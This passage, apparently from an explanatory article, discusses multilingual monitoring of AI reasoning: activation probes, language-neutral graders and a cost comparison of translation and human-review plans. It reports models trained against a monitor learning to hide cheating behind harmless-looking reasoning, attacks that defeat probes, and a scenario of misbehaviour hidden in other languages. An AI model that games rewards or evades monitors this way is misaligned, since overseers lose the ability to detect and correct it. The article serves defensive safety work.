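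This is an easier form of the threshold problem from the invented Thai monitor. The scores still put harmful and harmless requests in roughly the right order, so a developer can recover much of the performance by moving the threshold. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved the results. Aziz and colleagues used 32 of each to build a classifier that strengthened the harmfulness signal when it flagged a request as harmful. In six low-resource languages, refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

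A monitor based on the same classifier could do better than those refusal rates suggest, because it doesn't need the model to refuse. In about two thirds of the Qwen model's remaining failures, the classifier correctly labelled the request harmful but the model answered anyway. For Gemma, though, 94% of the remaining failures were classifier mistakes. Transfer between languages was easy except for Llama, which became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages. Llama improved only after calibration with examples from the target language.

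The method added between 0.7% and 2.2% to the models' response time, far less than having a second model read the text would add. But it requires access to activations, which outside evaluators often lack, and Aziz and colleagues tested it only on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also studied requests from users rather than a model's own plans.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, deals with those plans. The researchers trained open models on coding tasks with a reward that depended on both the task and a monitor. As in OpenAI's earlier experiment, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Simple probes on the activations during that reasoning still caught a high share of the cheating after the text monitor had failed.

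These results make probes the most promising way to catch an admission in a language the monitor can't read. Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 that activations can also reveal a language switch before it happens. An obvious next experiment is to train a probe on English admissions of cheating and test it on the same admissions in Chinese and Swahili. However, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports that deliberate attacks defeated several kinds of probes, though some were harder to defeat than others and evasion lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

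### Making graders neutral between languages

Errors in a grader matter more than errors in a monitor outside training, because the model can learn from the grader's errors. The safest grader ignores the language, like DeepSeek's rule for final answers in mathematics. Where that is impossible, the grader can compare meanings instead of words, as HaloGuard's filter for refused translations does. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers that depends mostly on its meaning, and the filter compares this list with those for 16 standard refusal phrases. Refusals in other languages had similarities between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine content between 0.40 and 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated the two.

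That works for a narrow question such as "is this a refusal?" It would probably be bad at telling "I will hardcode the answers" from "I will not hardcode the answers", because the two have nearly the same embedding in many models. Judging reasoning requires a grader that can follow an argument, and a developer then has to test whether the grader's scores depend on language.

The standard test is to give the grader translated copies of the same answer. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* did this with 100 examples per language, keeping the original prompt and translating the response into ten languages. If Δ is the difference between a translation's score and the score in the prompt's language, consistency is

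$$e^{-k|\Delta|}$$

where k sets how quickly consistency falls as the scores move apart. With k = 1, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a difference of 1 gives 0.37. Two of the reward models turned out to favour English.

For training, developers should also keep the sign of Δ, which this formula discards, because scores that are too high in one language reward the model for switching to it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a response to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the same threshold rejected the English version and accepted the Ukrainian one.

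When a judge's verdicts differ between languages, the difference doesn't show which verdict is right. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash rated a one-line prediction of someone's credit score safe in English and unsafe in Hindi translation, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. A judge can also be perfectly consistent by always giving the same answer, so *When Languages Disagree* checked accuracy as well as agreement when it trained judges to be more consistent, and both improved. Taking a vote across languages was unreliable, and did much worse than the original judge on two of the paper's tests.

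Translation can distort the test. In *Lost in Translation*, weaker translators lowered the judges' accuracy but left their ranking unchanged, so translated copies are safer for choosing between graders than for measuring the size of a gap. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) treats the effect of translated wording on judges as a separate bias, and tests on native speakers' text as well as translations. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) avoids translation by having models write new conversations in each language to the same specification, then checks whether the judge ranks the models in the same order across languages. The researchers acknowledge that a change in the ranking could also mean that some models write worse in that language.

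Correcting scores by language fails on text that mixes languages. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. One precaution is to withhold the grader's reward whenever the detector is uncertain, but the result depends on how the developer withholds it. Suppose a model writes eight answers, five of them correct, and the detector is unsure about two of the correct ones.

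If the developer gives those two a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48. The two correct answers then get a GRPO advantage of −0.77, the same as the wrong ones. This penalizes mixing languages and has all the drawbacks of a language reward. If the developer instead leaves the two answers out of the group, three of the remaining six are correct, so the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Leaving them out seems better, because answers that confuse the detector then have no effect on training. This still depends on the detector reporting low confidence when it should, and the one in the M-Thinker experiments labeled a heavily mixed response as Thai with almost complete confidence. Checking each sentence separately would help.

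### What it would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how the text-based designs compare. A company monitors one million traces a day, each 10,000 tokens long, or 10 billion tokens in total. The assumptions are:

- 850,000 traces are entirely in English, 100,000 are entirely in the user's own language, and 50,000 are in English with a 1,000-token passage in another language.
- One trace in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, and in mixed traces only the foreign passage reveals it.
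- The monitor is the one from the Thai example, with a separate threshold for each language. It catches 90% of bad traces in English and 62% in other languages, with false alarms on 2% of harmless traces. After translation, it catches 86%.
- Language detection recognises every trace that is entirely in another language, finds 80% of the foreign passages in mixed traces, and wrongly flags a 1,000-token passage in 1% of English traces.
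- Translation costs $0.50 per million tokens and runs at 200 tokens a second. A human reviewer takes five minutes per trace, costs $30 an hour and recognises every bad trace.

The last column of the table differs in one assumption, which is that all 1,000 bad traces are mixed, as they might be if training had taught the model to hide its misbehaviour in other languages.

| Plan | Tokens translated | Extra cost per day | Added delay | Bad traces missed | Missed if all bad traces are mixed |
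|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 0 | $0 | None | 142 | 380 |
| Translate everything | 10 billion | $5,000 | 50 seconds for every trace | 106 | 140 |
| Translate flagged passages | 1.05 billion | $524 | 5 seconds for a passage, 50 for a whole trace | 108 | 188 |
| Human review of every switch | 0 | $121,250 | At least 5 minutes for flagged traces | 126 | 76 |

Under the original assumptions, translating only the flagged passages is the obvious choice because it costs about a tenth as much as translating everything and misses only two more bad traces. Of the 108 bad traces it misses, 85 are in English, so the developer would gain more from a better monitor than from better translation.

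Human review looks poor by comparison. Detection would send reviewers 48,500 traces a day, enough work for about 500 people, and 99.9% of those traces would be harmless. Reviewers would also never see traces written entirely in the user's language, because these contain no switch to detect. But if the model hides its misbehaviour in mixed text, human review misses the fewest bad traces, and the gap in missed traces between the two translation plans grows from 2 to 48. The right choice therefore depends partly on why the model switches languages. A sensible compromise would be to translate flagged passages every day and have people review a random sample of switches to find out whether misbehaviour is more common in traces that contain them.

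Under every plan, the monitor itself would still raise about 20,000 false alarms a day, so a stronger model would need to sort the alarms before people saw them. A multilingual guardrail would remove the cost of translation but not the false alarms. If HaloGuard's average error rates on seven prompt-safety benchmarks (4.3% false alarms and 9.5% misses) carried over to traces, it would raise about 43,000 false alarms a day and miss 95 bad traces.

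Much of the harm from a careless design would fall on people who write in languages other than English. With one threshold for every language, the Thai monitor flagged 15% of harmless traces. At that rate, the 99,900 harmless traces here that are entirely in the user's language would produce about 15,000 false alarms a day, compared with 2,000 under separate thresholds. If an alarm blocks an answer or suspends an account, this would happen to a Thai speaker with an ordinary question more than seven times as often as to an English speaker. Translating only flagged passages is fairer on false alarms, but these users would still face the longest delays unless the developer splits their traces into pieces and translates them in parallel. With human review, strangers would also read conversations because of the language in them, usually without any sign of misbehaviour.
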